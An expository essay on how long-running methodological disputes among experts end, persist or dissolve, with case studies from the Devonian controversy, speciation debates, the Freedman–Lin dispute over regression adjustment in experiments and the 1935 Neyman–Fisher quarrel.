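# How long-running methodological disputes among experts end, persist or dissolve

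## Kinds of expert dispute and the ways they can end

A methodological dispute is a disagreement among experts about how to reason from evidence. The two sides have similar training and can look at the same data, but they reach different conclusions because they disagree about what the data allow them to infer. In the Methodenstreit of the late nineteenth century, German-speaking economists argued over whether their subject should build on history or on general theory. Statisticians have argued for about a century over whether a hypothesis can have a probability. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, some researchers want a mathematical theory of agents first, and others prefer to experiment on existing models. Zemplén, in *Polarisation in extended scientific controversies*, counts the Methodenstreit among controversies that lasted several generations,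 and finds that the camps in such cases tend to polarise.

Many scientific disputes are simpler than methodological ones. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling team at Imperial College, disagreed publicly about what share of infected people the virus killed, a question that better data could answer. Better data help less in a methodological dispute because each side interprets them by its own rules.

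Cocchiaro and Trpin, in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, ask whether experts in this position may reasonably hold their ground. They call people with roughly the same evidence and abilities epistemic peers. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become less confident, because at least one of them has made a mistake and neither can tell which. Cocchiaro and Trpin think scientists who disagree with their peers have the same reason to become less confident. But they think scientists also have a reason to persist when more inquiry is on the way, because a field does better if rival teams continue, since early agreement might settle on something false. In their view, neither reason cancels the other, so a long dispute is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

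### Lists of endings

In Engelhardt and Caplan's collection *Scientific controversies* (1987), the philosophers Ernan McMullin and Tom Beauchamp each list ways that disputes can end, and both lists are much used. McMullin distinguishes three endings. In a resolution, argument and evidence decide the question by the field's own standards. In a closure, authority, procedure or a loss of resources ends the dispute, whatever the state of the argument. In an abandonment, the participants lose interest and the question stays unanswered.

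Continental drift is an example of resolution, and it shows that a field can resolve a dispute without answering the question that started it. Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass, partly to explain why similar animals and plants turn up on continents now far apart. Some sixty years later almost all geologists accepted a much modified version. The decisive evidence came from magnetism in old rocks, not from animals. The philosopher Marcelo Dascal points out in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics* that the puzzle about the distribution of species was still open in 1971, when the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, a former opponent of drift, counted four incompatible explanations of where the early marsupials lived.

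A dispute that seems settled can continue or reopen. In 1862 the French Academy ruled for Louis Pasteur against Félix Pouchet on whether life arises spontaneously from non-living matter, but the argument went on for years. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, recounts how European governments that had banned saccharin as unsafe allowed it again in both world wars, when sugar ran short, and prohibited it between the wars, decisions that had little to do with toxicology.

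For abandonment Vallverdú gives the quarrel between the anatomists Cajal and Golgi over the structure of the nervous system, which stopped when they died. (Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents die is a stronger claim, since there the survivors have an answer.)

Beauchamp distinguishes five endings:

- Sound argument. Someone reaches the correct position, which makes the others incorrect. The two diners add up the bill again.
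- Consensus. The community comes to agree that one view is best, without a decisive argument, a formal procedure or a bargain. A rough example is the agreement among biologists by 1963 that new species form almost only where geography separates populations. They had arguments for it, but nothing conclusive, and it later came apart.
- Procedure. A formal process ends the matter. The American Psychiatric Association held a referendum of its members on whether to classify homosexuality as a disorder.
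- Natural death. Interest fades, as in McMullin's abandonment.
- Negotiation. The parties arrange a settlement that all of them can accept. Experts on a European Union grant panel who disagree about a proposal may agree to average their scores, a practice that Cocchiaro and Trpin describe.

Beauchamp uses "closure" for all five kinds of ending, while McMullin keeps it for those that do not rest on the merits. Beauchamp warns, in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), that the ordinary word blurs a final resolution with a mere stop. McMullin's narrower use is safer because, from outside, a field that has resolved a dispute looks much the same as one that has just stopped arguing. Beauchamp's category of sound argument also requires that the winning position be correct, whereas McMullin's resolution requires only that the participants agree on the merits by what they take to be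 proper standards, so under McMullin's definition a field can resolve a dispute and still be wrong.

Dascal complains that both lists give too little weight to disputes that end with the opponents changing their positions, or only seeing more clearly where they differ. The best-documented case of changed positions is from geology.

### The Devonian controversy

In 1834 Henry De la Beche reported fossil plants in the greywacke of Devon, in south-west England, a dark, hard rock that geologists took to be very old. Roderick Murchison, who had never seen the Devon strata, replied that De la Beche had misread them. The plants were of kinds known from the much younger coal-bearing rocks of the Carboniferous period, so he argued that the layers containing them must lie on top of the greywacke, separated from it by a gap in the rock record representing a long stretch of time. The dispute was methodological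 because it concerned whether to judge a layer's age by its fossils or by its type of rock. It also mattered financially, since a landowner who drilled for coal in strata too old to contain any would find nothing.

De la Beche thought Murchison was putting theory before observation. In a letter quoted in the University of Virginia's *Devonian Controversy*, he pictured himself pointing to his nose while his critics explained that they had already classed him among men without noses.

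Both men then lost part of their case. De la Beche admitted that his map was wrong and that the plants lay on top. Murchison went to Devon in 1836 with his ally Adam Sedgwick to look for the gap, but there was none, and he took about three years to give up the idea. Agreement on these facts made the quarrel worse, because an unbroken pile with Carboniferous rock above Silurian or older rock left no room for rock from the time in between.

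In 1839 Murchison and Sedgwick proposed that much of the disputed rock was of neither age but belonged to an unrecognised period between the Silurian and the Carboniferous, which they named the Devonian. The proposal almost failed. On a tour of the Rhineland Murchison reclassified most of the old greywacke as Devonian, then had to change much of it back to Silurian, and Sedgwick lost faith in the idea altogether. It survived because William Lonsdale and other specialists found a distinct intermediate group of species among the fossils the two men had sent home to London. Murchison traced the same sequence in Russia, and by the early 1840s the Devonian was standard geology.

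Martin Rudwick, the historian who reconstructed the affair almost day by day, compares the outcome to a treaty that preserved what each side refused to give up. Stephen Jay Gould, who reviewed Rudwick's book in The New York Review of Books in 1986, thought it a clear victory for Murchison, because geologists went on to date rocks by their fossils. The two are judging different things. Neither side's opening position on the age of the Devon strata survived, but Murchison won on the method, with an amendment De la Beche had pressed for, that different environments can hold different species at the same time. The dispute counts as resolved in McMullin's sense because of the new fossils, although Murchison also canvassed the Geological Society and wrote an account of the discovery that gave his opponent no credit.

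### Disputes about relative frequency

Many disputes in biology are about how often each of several processes produces some phenomenon, when everyone accepts that more than one of them does. Biologists rarely settle these disputes and usually abandon them after decades of argument (Kovaka and Novick 2024, *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*).

The dispute over how species originate is an example. From the 1940s to the 1960s Ernst Mayr argued that a population almost never splits into two species unless geography divides it, because interbreeding would keep mixing the genes. Most biologists agreed. Then theoretical work in the 1960s showed that a population could split without being divided if selection favoured extreme traits over middling ones, and models from the 1980s showed that this could happen under a wider range of conditions than people had supposed.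 Biologists later used genetic methods to identify actual cases. The remaining question was how often it happens, which is hard to estimate and which some biologists came to find not very interesting. Several have urged their colleagues to stop sorting cases by whether geography divided the population.

The argument did produce knowledge of the conditions under which each process can work, but Kovaka and Novick add that it also destroyed some knowledge. A biologist who attributed the origin of a particular species to geographic separation in 1963 might have been right and had good grounds. Once biologists learned that a second process could produce the same result, those grounds were no longer enough, even if the attribution was true. One of the paper's reviewers objected that such claims never had good grounds. Kovaka and Novick reply that grounds should be judged by the standards of their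 time, and that nobody can be required to rule out an alternative that the best evidence then made implausible. That seems fair, though whether this counts as a loss of knowledge depends partly on how one defines knowledge.

### Some statistics

A small invented trial is enough to explain the vocabulary of statistical disputes. Six patients take part, a lottery picks three of them to receive a sleeping drug, and the outcome is hours of sleep.

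| Patient | Hours with drug | Hours without drug | Effect | Received | Hours observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 2 | drug | 9 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 | drug | 8 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 1 | drug | 7 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 2 | nothing | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 1 | nothing | 5 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 0 | nothing | 4 |

The second and third columns hold potential outcomes: the value a patient's outcome would take under each treatment, whether or not the patient receives it. Nobody can observe both for the same patient, so a real experimenter would have only the last two columns. The average treatment effect is the mean of the individual effects, here 1 hour. The experimenter sees an average of 8 hours with the drug and 5 without, a difference of 3 hours, because the lottery happened to give the drug to people who sleep well anyway.

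A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to discredit, usually that a treatment does nothing. The sharp null is that the drug has no effect on any patient, and the average null is that its effects average to zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the sharp null were true, each patient would have slept the same hours in either group. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six patients for the drug group, only the choice of A, B and C gives that group a lead of 3 hours or more, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error. Someone who always rejects at p-values of 0.05 or below will make this error in at most 5% of the trials where the null is true.

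That is frequentist reasoning, which judges a method by its error rates over repeated use. Bayesian reasoning gives each hypothesis a probability before the data arrive, the prior, and updates it. The link between prior and data is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data regarded as a function of the unknown quantity. Say ten new patients take the drug and seven sleep better. If each has the same chance θ of doing so, independently of the others, the likelihood is

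L(θ) = 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³.

The probability of seven successes in ten trials is about 0.27 if θ = 0.7 and 0.12 if θ = 0.5, so the data are about 2.3 times as probable under the first value. A Bayesian who considers only these two values and initially thinks them equally probable ends with a probability of 69% for θ = 0.7. One who starts at 10% ends at 20%. A frequentist who tests θ = 0.5 uses no prior and calculates the probability of seven or more successes if θ = 0.5, which is about 17%.

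The last tool is the causal graph, or DAG, a diagram without cycles whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. Suppose doctors had chosen who got the drug, and had given it mostly to older patients, who sleep less. The graph would have three arrows:

age → drug, age → sleep, drug → sleep.

Comparing the two groups directly would then mix the drug's effect with the effect of age and make the drug look worse than it is. Assigning the drug by lottery removes the arrow from age to drug.

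### Four things a dispute can be about

McMullin also sorted controversies by subject, into those about facts, those about theories, those about principles, and those that mix science with politics or morals. According to Vallverdú's summary, controversies about principles, including principles of method, are the hardest to end. Nearly all methodological disputes fall into this category, so it is too coarse for sorting them. A more useful way to sort them is by which of four things the opponents disagree about.

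Experts may disagree about whether a statement follows from premises they share. For example, they may dispute whether the difference between the two groups, averaged over all 20 possible lotteries, equals the average treatment effect. It does, and a doubter can check this by listing the 20 cases or reading a proof. Anyone who still objects has to find a mistake in the proof.

Experts may disagree about which premises to accept. The two Bayesians above agree on the data and the arithmetic, but they end at 69% and 20% because they started with different priors. No calculation from their shared premises can tell them which prior to use, though further evidence would bring their conclusions closer together. The Devon dispute was largely of this type. Both men started from a premise about whether fossils or rock type give the age of a layer, and deciding that question took evidence from well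 outside Devon.

Experts may also want answers to different questions. One doctor reports that the drug adds an hour of sleep on average, another that it does nothing for B and F. Both are right, but they can argue for a long time if each thinks the other is answering the same question. Biologists changed the question when they stopped asking how often species form without geographic separation and asked instead what conditions allow it. Drawing on the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's work on technology, Vallverdú lists redefining the problem as a separate way for a dispute to end.

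Finally, experts may disagree about which language to work in. Statisticians who follow Donald Rubin write causal claims as potential outcomes, while those who follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl start from graphs. A rule for translating the statements and theorems of one framework into those of another can show whether the two sides contradict each other at all. People who accept the translation may still argue about which language makes mistakes easier to spot, since the translation can't show that.

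A single dispute can involve several of these at once, and experts may settle one part, such as the derivation, while still disagreeing about another, such as the premises.

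## A dispute settled by a theorem: regression adjustment in experiments

In the six-patient sleep trial, an unlucky draw made a true average effect of 1 hour look like 3. Researchers often correct for this kind of bad luck with covariates, facts about the participants recorded before treatment began. Suppose the experimenter had noted how long each patient slept the week before, and the figures happened to match the "without drug" column: 7, 8 and 6 hours in the drug group, and 6, 5 and 4 in the other. The drug group was already sleeping 2 hours longer on average before anyone took a pill.

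Regression adjustment estimates how much of the result this head start explains, by fitting an equation:

hours = α + τ × drug + β × earlier hours + error,

where "drug" is 1 for patients who took it and 0 for the rest. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the α, τ and β that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Here β comes out at 0.75, so the head start accounts for 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 hours of the difference. The remaining 1.5 hours is τ, the adjusted estimate of the drug's effect.

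Researchers adjust mainly to make their estimates more precise. Over the 20 possible lotteries, the unadjusted estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.26 hours and the adjusted one about 0.51. The statistician Winston Lin gives a more typical case in *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments*. A researcher testing the effect of an education programme on tenth-grade reading scores can adjust for the same pupils' ninth-grade scores, which explain much of the variation in the tenth-grade scores.

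### Freedman's objections

David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, criticised regression adjustment in two papers in 2008, the year he died: *On regression adjustments to experimental data* and *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*. He used a model Jerzy Neyman had published in 1923, in which each subject has fixed potential outcomes and chance enters only through the lottery. The regression equation assumes much more: that the treatment adds the same amount for everyone, that outcomes rise with the covariate in a straight line, and that the rest is random error. A lottery guarantees none of this, and the first assumption is false in the sleep trial, where the drug adds 2 hours for patient A and nothing for B. Freedman wrote, "Since randomization does not justify the models, almost anything can happen."

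Freedman showed that if a treatment's effect varies with a covariate, adjusting for that covariate can make the estimate less precise, however large the experiment. Researchers had generally believed that in a large sample, adjusting for a covariate related to the outcome would improve precision.

Software can also report the wrong standard error, which is an estimate of how much a result would typically vary from one random assignment to another. In one of Freedman's examples, half the subjects get treatment B, a quarter each get A and C, and the researcher compares A with C. With n subjects, the true variance (the square of the standard error) is about 6/n, but the usual formula gives 8/n. If responses to B are less spread out, the formula gives 5/n, although B has no part in the comparison and the true variance is still about 6/n. In both cases, the percentage error does not shrink as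 the experiment gets larger.

Finally, the adjusted estimate is biased, meaning that its average over all possible lotteries differs from the average treatment effect. In the sleep trial, the estimate averages about 1.25 hours, while the average treatment effect is 1 hour. The bias arises because the same lottery that makes the groups unequal also determines which outcomes the experimenter sees, and so affects the estimate of β. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it matters mainly in small experiments.

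Freedman advised researchers to report simple averages first and regressions afterwards. According to Lin, many people took Freedman's papers to mean that adjustment was a bad idea. The critique strongly influenced political science and criminology, and referees in development economics began to cite it.

### Lin's theorem

Lin replied in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data* (2013), which appeared in the same journal as the second of Freedman's papers. He compared three estimators of the average treatment effect:

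- Unadjusted: the difference between the two groups' average outcomes.
- Pooled: the usual regression, with one slope β for both groups.
- Interacted: a regression that adds the term treatment × (covariate − its mean), called a treatment-by-covariate interaction. This amounts to fitting a separate line in each group and using the two lines to predict the average outcome if everyone were treated and if nobody were.

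To explain why separate lines help, Lin borrows a problem from survey sampling. A researcher wants the average area of the leaves on a plant. Weighing a leaf is quick and measuring its area is slow, so he weighs every leaf but measures only a random sample. If the sampled leaves are lighter than average, their area is probably below average too, and he can correct for it:

estimated mean area = sample mean area + q × (mean weight of all leaves − mean weight of sample).

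With q = 0 the estimate is just the sample mean, so the value of q that makes the estimate most precise does at least as well as the sample mean. That value is the least-squares slope of area on weight among all the leaves, even if the true relation is a curve. The researcher has to estimate the slope from his sample, which adds an error equal to the error in the slope times the gap in mean weight. Both shrink like 1/√n, where n is now the number of leaves measured, so their product shrinks like 1/n and in a large sample is negligible beside the ordinary sampling error.

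This problem arises twice in an experiment, once for each treatment. Group A is a random sample of everyone in the study. The researcher knows everyone's covariate but sees the outcome under treatment A only for that sample. The same is true for B, so each group needs its own slope. Lin proved that, in large samples, the difference between the two corrected averages is at least as precise as either of the other estimators.

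With a single covariate the result is easy to read from two formulas. Let n be the number of subjects, p the share of them in group A, σ² the variance of the covariate, and Q_A and Q_B the slopes of the outcome on the covariate under each treatment. In large samples,

unadjusted variance − interacted variance = σ² × [(1 − p)Q_A + pQ_B]² / [np(1 − p)],

pooled variance − interacted variance = σ² × (2p − 1)² × (Q_A − Q_B)² / [np(1 − p)].

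Both right-hand sides contain only squares and positive numbers, so neither can be negative. The pooled and interacted estimators are equally precise when the two groups are the same size (p = 1/2) or the slopes are equal.

In Lin's example, the slope is 10 under A and 2 under B. Suppose random assignment leaves group A's average covariate one unit below the study average. If the groups are the same size, B's average is one unit above the study average. If A has 90% of the subjects, B's average is nine units above it.

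| Split | Method | Added to A's average | Subtracted from B's average | Change in estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | separate slopes, 10 and 2 | 10 | 2 | +12 |
| 50/50 | pooled slope, 6 | 6 | 6 | +12 |
| 90/10 | separate slopes, 10 and 2 | 10 | 18 | +28 |
| 90/10 | pooled slope, 9.2 | 9.2 | 82.8 | +92 |

With equal groups, the pooled slope corrects A too little and B too much, and the two errors cancel. In the 90/10 split, the pooled slope is close to A's slope of 10 because most of the data come from A, but most of the adjustment applies to B, where the right slope is 2. The correct adjustment is 28, and the pooled method overshoots it by 64. That is worse than no adjustment, which would leave the estimate only 28 short.

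Lin also simulated an experiment on 1,000 subjects in which the true relations were strongly curved and the treatment effect varied widely with the covariate. With three-quarters of the subjects in group A, the standard deviation of the estimated effect was 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with pooled adjustment and 0.081 with interactions. With groups of equal size, both kinds of adjustment reduced it slightly, from 0.053 to 0.047.

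For the standard errors, Lin used the existing Huber–White or "sandwich" estimator, which does not assume that errors are equally spread for all subjects. He proved that under Neyman's model, in large samples, the resulting standard errors are either right or too large. They can be too large because researchers never observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so they can't fully determine how much the effect varies between people. Freedman had criticised the sandwich estimator in 2006, but Lin answered that the criticism does not apply here because the estimated effect approaches the true one even when the regression equation is wrong.

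Lin argued that the bias, which he did not remove, is usually minor. In data on 157 men from an experiment at a Canadian university, he estimated it at 0.0002 grade points, compared with a standard error of 0.146. He also doubted that unbiasedness is much comfort once a lottery has produced visibly unequal groups. In the sleep trial, for example, the unadjusted estimate is right on average over the 20 possible lotteries but off by 2 hours in the one that took place.

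### Why a proof was enough

Freedman and Lin both used Neyman's model to estimate the average treatment effect. Lin also adopted Freedman's regularity conditions and extended them to several covariates. Roughly, these conditions require that extreme values have limited influence, that averages converge as the experiment grows, and that neither group's share shrinks to zero. A reader who accepted Freedman's theorems could therefore reject Lin's only by finding a mistake in the proof.

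The dispute was also easier to settle because Lin's theorem contradicts none of Freedman's. Freedman had not analysed interactions, and guessed in a remark that they could "probably be accommodated too". He had also proved that with two equal groups, pooled adjustment cannot hurt precision in large samples, though he and others tended to leave this out when they summarised his work. Lin refuted the general warning that people took from Freedman's papers. Freedman did not live to reply, so the agreement that followed was among other statisticians.

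A published proof was not enough to settle the dispute. Yang and Tsiatis had published a similar result about precision in 2001, and Tsiatis and colleagues published another in 2008, both assuming that the subjects are a random sample from an infinite population. Lin writes that few people knew of these results and that Freedman apparently did not, although an answer to his objection about precision had been in print for seven years when his papers appeared. Lin's version was probably harder to overlook because Lin named Freedman in the title and kept his assumptions.

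Lin agreed with Freedman that researchers should present unadjusted results first. Someone who is free to choose covariates can run many regressions and report the most flattering, a practice known as specification search. The difference between two averages involves no choice of covariates, and Lin calls it the "hands above the table" estimate. A theorem about precision doesn't solve the problem of specification search, but requiring researchers to choose their covariates before they see the results helps.

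### Practice since 2013

Some economists remained wary for a time. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes Freedman's warning and recommends methods that rely on randomization alone, with regression used only "with care". By 2024, *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* presented Freedman's critique together with "a resolution popularized by Lin".

Regulators now accept adjustment, though on somewhat different terms. In *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), the US FDA tells drug companies that linear adjustment is valid for estimating the average treatment effect even when the model is wrong, citing Lin. The agency accepts the usual standard errors in two-group trials with equal allocation and recommends that companies consider robust ones in other trials. It allows interactions between treatment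 and covariates, still accepts unadjusted analyses, and wants companies to settle the details of the analysis before anyone sees which treatment did better.

The European Medicines Agency is stricter. Its *Guideline on adjustment for baseline covariates in clinical trials* (2015) also requires companies to choose covariates in advance, but according to Brandt's (2023) summary in *Covariate Adjustment*, it rules out treatment-by-covariate interactions in the primary analysis. This excludes the estimator in Lin's theorem, although in a large trial with two groups of equal size, the exclusion does not reduce precision. The agency's draft work plan included a question-and-answer document on covariates for 2026, according to EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians.

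Choosing covariates in advance seems to have become normal, at least in published trials. The review *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* found that researchers had chosen them in advance in 73 of the 82 studies that reported an adjusted relative risk.

*How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (Shao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much adjustment helps, from a reanalysis of 50 trials with 29,094 participants. Adjustment reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. With a 13.3% reduction, a trial could reach the same precision with about 13% fewer participants. The pooled method rarely lost precision, but the interacted method sometimes did in the smaller trials, probably because it estimates more slopes from the same data. Shao and colleagues therefore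 recommend the pooled method with a few covariates chosen in advance and robust standard errors. This is largely the practice that Freedman attacked, with Lin's correction to the standard errors. The recommendation doesn't conflict with Lin's theorem, which concerns large samples.

### What is still open

Small trials remain the main subject of argument. In *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Abadie, Ghadiri and colleagues (2025) identify two problems with Lin's answer. It doesn't remove the bias, and its extra interaction terms can make the estimate depend heavily on a few unusual subjects. They remove the bias by calculating each person's adjustment from everyone else's data, so that a person's own outcome and treatment can't influence it. This makes the estimate exactly unbiased at any sample size, and in large samples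 it is as precise as Lin's. To limit the influence of unusual subjects, they use ridge regression, which pulls the slopes towards zero.

A trial can also be too small for the number of covariates. In *Adjusting for Many Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials with GLMs*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a trial with 400 patients and a yes-or-no outcome. An existing method had little bias with 5 covariates, but the bias became serious as they raised the number towards 60, even though the regression had the correct form. They propose another leave-one-out method, which stayed almost unbiased throughout, but they say their theory of it is far from complete. The FDA gives no general rule and asks companies to consult it if they plan to adjust for many covariates.

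Yes-or-no outcomes raise a further difficulty, because researchers often report them as odds ratios, which compare the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) in two groups. In an invented example from the FDA, half the patients have some biomarker, and 80% of them recover on the drug against 33.3% on placebo. Among the other half, the figures are 25% and 4%. The odds ratio is 8.0 in each half but 4.8 for all the patients together, even though the random assignment and the arithmetic are sound. An analysis that adjusts for the biomarker in the usual way estimates the 8.0, and one that ignores it estimates the 4.8. *Current practice on covariate adjustment and stratified analysis*, a 2023 survey of 122 trial statisticians, suggested that this distinction is still not well understood.

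## A dispute over two different hypotheses: Neyman and Fisher in 1935

Lin could answer Freedman with a theorem because both men were estimating the same quantity. When Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics, fell out in March 1935, they were testing different hypotheses.

Neyman presented a paper on agricultural experiments to the Royal Statistical Society. He used the potential outcomes he had introduced in 1923 to examine two designs that Fisher had made popular, randomized blocks and Latin squares. He concluded that Fisher's standard test was sound for blocks but biased for Latin squares, with a "tendency to discover differentiation when it does not exist". He added that the bias was probably too small to matter in practice.

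Fisher replied that he had hoped Neyman would speak on a subject he knew, and called him "somewhat unwise in his choice of topics". *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) reports that the two had respected each other until then and never reconciled. A week after a later meeting at which Neyman criticised a colleague's paper, Fisher came to Neyman's room at University College London and demanded that he lecture only from Fisher's books. When Neyman refused, Fisher promised to oppose him in everything and banged the door on his way out.

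*Added values* (Senn, 2004) traces part of Fisher's irritation to an earlier episode involving the American statistician Samuel Wilks. In 1933 Wilks submitted a long proof that Fisher's test was valid, and Fisher, who refereed it, thought it redundant. In 1935 Neyman became the second mathematician to bring him a proof about the test, this time that it was invalid.

### Blocks and squares

Soil varies across a field, so a fertiliser can look effective just because it was applied to good soil. In a randomized block design, the experimenter divides the field into blocks of similar soil, each with one plot per treatment, and assigns the treatments at random within each block. A Latin square accounts for soil variation in two directions, such as north–south and east–west. The plots form a grid in which each treatment appears once in every row and once in every column, as in the rows ABC, BCA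 and CAB. The experimenter picks one such arrangement at random.

Fisher's test, now usually called the F-test, divides the treatment mean square by the residual mean square. The first measures how far apart the treatments' average yields are, and the second measures the variation left after allowing for treatments and for blocks (or rows and columns). If the treatments do nothing, both reflect only differences between plots and should be of similar size. A ratio far above 1 is therefore evidence that the treatments differ. The cutoff comes from a theoretical curve, the F-distribution, and should keep the Type I error rate at 5%.

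### Two null hypotheses

Write X_ij(t) for the yield of plot j in block i under treatment t. The sharp null, which statisticians usually attribute to Fisher, is then

X_ij(t) = X_ij(t′) for every plot and every pair of treatments.

Neyman's average null requires only that the treatments have equal mean yields over the whole field. If a drug gave one patient an extra hour of sleep, took an hour from another and had no effect on anyone else, the average null would be true but the sharp null would be false.

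Neyman told the meeting that small differences in how varieties respond to local soil did not matter to a farmer, who wants to know which variety yields more on a large field. Fisher refused to argue about that. He allowed that "the question which Dr. Neyman thinks should be answered is more important", but said his test was meant to answer a different one.

The two hypotheses coincide if treatment effects are additive, meaning that each plot has its own fertility U_ij and each treatment adds the same amount everywhere:

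X_ij(t) = U_ij + τ(t).

The difference between two treatments is then the same on every plot, so it can average zero only by being zero throughout.

### The missing term

Neyman judged the test by the expected values of the treatment and residual mean squares, meaning their averages over all possible random assignments. He called the test unbiased if the two expected values were equal whenever the average null was true. He found that they were equal for randomized blocks, but that for Latin squares the residual mean square was generally too small, which would make the ratio of treatment to residual mean square too large.

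Both results rest on an algebraic mistake. Let B_i(t) be the difference between block i's average yield under treatment t and the whole field's average under t, and let B̄_i be the mean of B_i(t) over the treatments. With N blocks and T treatments, the expected residual mean square includes the term

Σ_i Σ_t [B_i(t) − B̄_i]² / [(N − 1)(T − 1)],

which Neyman left out. The term is positive if some blocks favour one treatment more than other blocks do, a pattern called a block-by-treatment interaction. Sabbaghi and Rubin illustrate it with four plots:

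| | Block 1, plot 1 | Block 1, plot 2 | Block 2, plot 1 | Block 2, plot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield with treatment 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Yield with treatment 2 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 50 |

Both treatments average 17.5, so the average null is true. There are four possible assignments. If d₁ and d₂ are the observed differences between the treatments in the two blocks, the treatment mean square is [(d₁ + d₂)/2]² and the residual mean square is [(d₁ − d₂)/2]².

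| Block 1 yields (treatments 1, 2) | Block 2 yields (treatments 1, 2) | Treatment mean square | Residual mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 20, 50 | 121 | 361 |
| 10, 2 | 30, 3 | 306.25 | 90.25 |
| 10, 15 | 20, 50 | 306.25 | 156.25 |
| 10, 15 | 30, 3 | 121 | 256 |
| Average | | 213.625 | 215.875 |

The averages differ by 2.25, which is the missing term. In block 1, the treatments average 10 and 8.5. These are 7.5 and 9 below the field average, and each of those differences is 0.75 from their mean of 8.25. The same is true in block 2, so the four squared deviations add up to 4 × 0.75² = 2.25.

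With the correction, the F-test for blocks tends to be conservative by Neyman's criterion. For Latin squares, the correction overturns his conclusion, because either the expected residual mean square or the expected treatment mean square can be larger. Sabbaghi and Rubin give two 3 × 3 squares in which the average null is true. The expected residual and treatment mean squares are 252.07 and 172.38 in one, and 4.96 and 6.77 in the other. The residual tends to be larger when the treatment effects depend strongly on the row and column gradients, and smaller when they depend mainly on the peculiarities of single plots.

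Fisher was the only person at the meeting to point to the faulty equation, though he didn't say what was missing. Neyman's student P. V. Sukhatme redid the calculation in a more general form and repeated the mistake. He also ran two sampling experiments that seemed to support Neyman, but the missing term happened to be zero in both.

### Expected mean squares and Type I error

Neyman's criterion, that the two mean squares have equal expectations, would not have settled the matter even with the right algebra. A Type I error rate depends on how often the ratio of the mean squares exceeds the cutoff, which equal expectations don't determine. In the four-plot example, the cutoff is about 161 and the largest possible ratio is 3.4, so the test never rejects.

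Sabbaghi and Rubin also construct a 4 × 4 Latin square that meets Neyman's criterion exactly. The plots in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 2 yield 1 whatever the treatment, and the other fourteen yield 0. The ratio is 3 if the two productive plots receive the same treatment and 0.5 if they don't. Both values are below the cutoff of 4.76, so the Type I error rate is zero instead of 5%. Neyman partly anticipated this, writing that his comparison "suggests, although it does not prove" a bias.

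### Corrections in the 1950s

The statistician Oscar Kempthorne noted in 1952 that the expected mean squares agree in a block design only if blocks and treatments don't interact. His colleague Martin Wilk extended this in 1955 and gave a physical reason to expect such interactions. Good blocking makes the plots within a block alike, so most of the variation in a treatment's effect will be between blocks. In 1957 Wilk and Kempthorne found, contrary to Neyman, that in Latin squares the expected mean square is usually larger for the residual than for treatments, but they overlooked the cases in which Neyman's inequality does hold. They attributed the disagreement to Neyman's simplifying assumptions and didn't call his result an error.

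David Cox, a British statistician, attended a six-week summer institute that Kempthorne chaired in 1957, and the next year he questioned the hypothesis itself. Cox argued that if a treatment's effect varies a lot between plots, an experimenter should find out why, and the average over one field may not be much help. Sabbaghi and Rubin were the first to fully correct the algebra for both designs without Wilk's extra assumptions, 79 years after the meeting.

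### The claimed cost to statistics

Sabbaghi and Rubin believe the quarrel did lasting damage because statisticians who design experiments dropped potential outcomes in favour of linear models with additive effects. Fisher never cited Neyman's 1935 paper in his book on experimental design. Fienberg and Tanur (1996), in *Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, argue that the rift also helped to push experimental design and survey sampling apart, with Fisher leading the first field and Neyman the second. Lin's proof, which treats each group in an experiment as a survey sample, suggests that the fields lost something by separating.

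Some statisticians still used potential outcomes after the quarrel. Kempthorne's 1952 textbook called them "conceptual yields", and they also appeared in Henry Scheffé's *The Analysis of Variance* (1959) and a 1964 textbook by Hodges and Lehmann. *From urn models to box models* credits Scheffé with helping to keep Neyman's ideas alive while the 1923 paper was available only in Polish with a German summary. Linear models also had a computational advantage unrelated to the quarrel, since Wilk remarked in 1955 that the computation for a full randomization test could be prohibitive. Rubin is not a neutral judge of how much harm the neglect of potential outcomes did, because his own work from 1974 on made them popular. The quarrel probably delayed their wider use, but nobody has shown by how much.

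### Ding's paradox

The sharp null implies the average null, so anyone who rejects the average null ought to reject the sharp null too. In *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, Ding (2014) showed that the usual tests often reject the average null but not the sharp null. In one simulation, he fixed the potential outcomes of 100 units and drew 1,000 random assignments into two groups of 50. Both tests rejected in 497 assignments, only the average-null test rejected in 15, and the sharp-null test never rejected alone. With groups of 70 and 30, and more variable outcomes under treatment, both tests rejected 8 times and the average-null test alone rejected 62 times.

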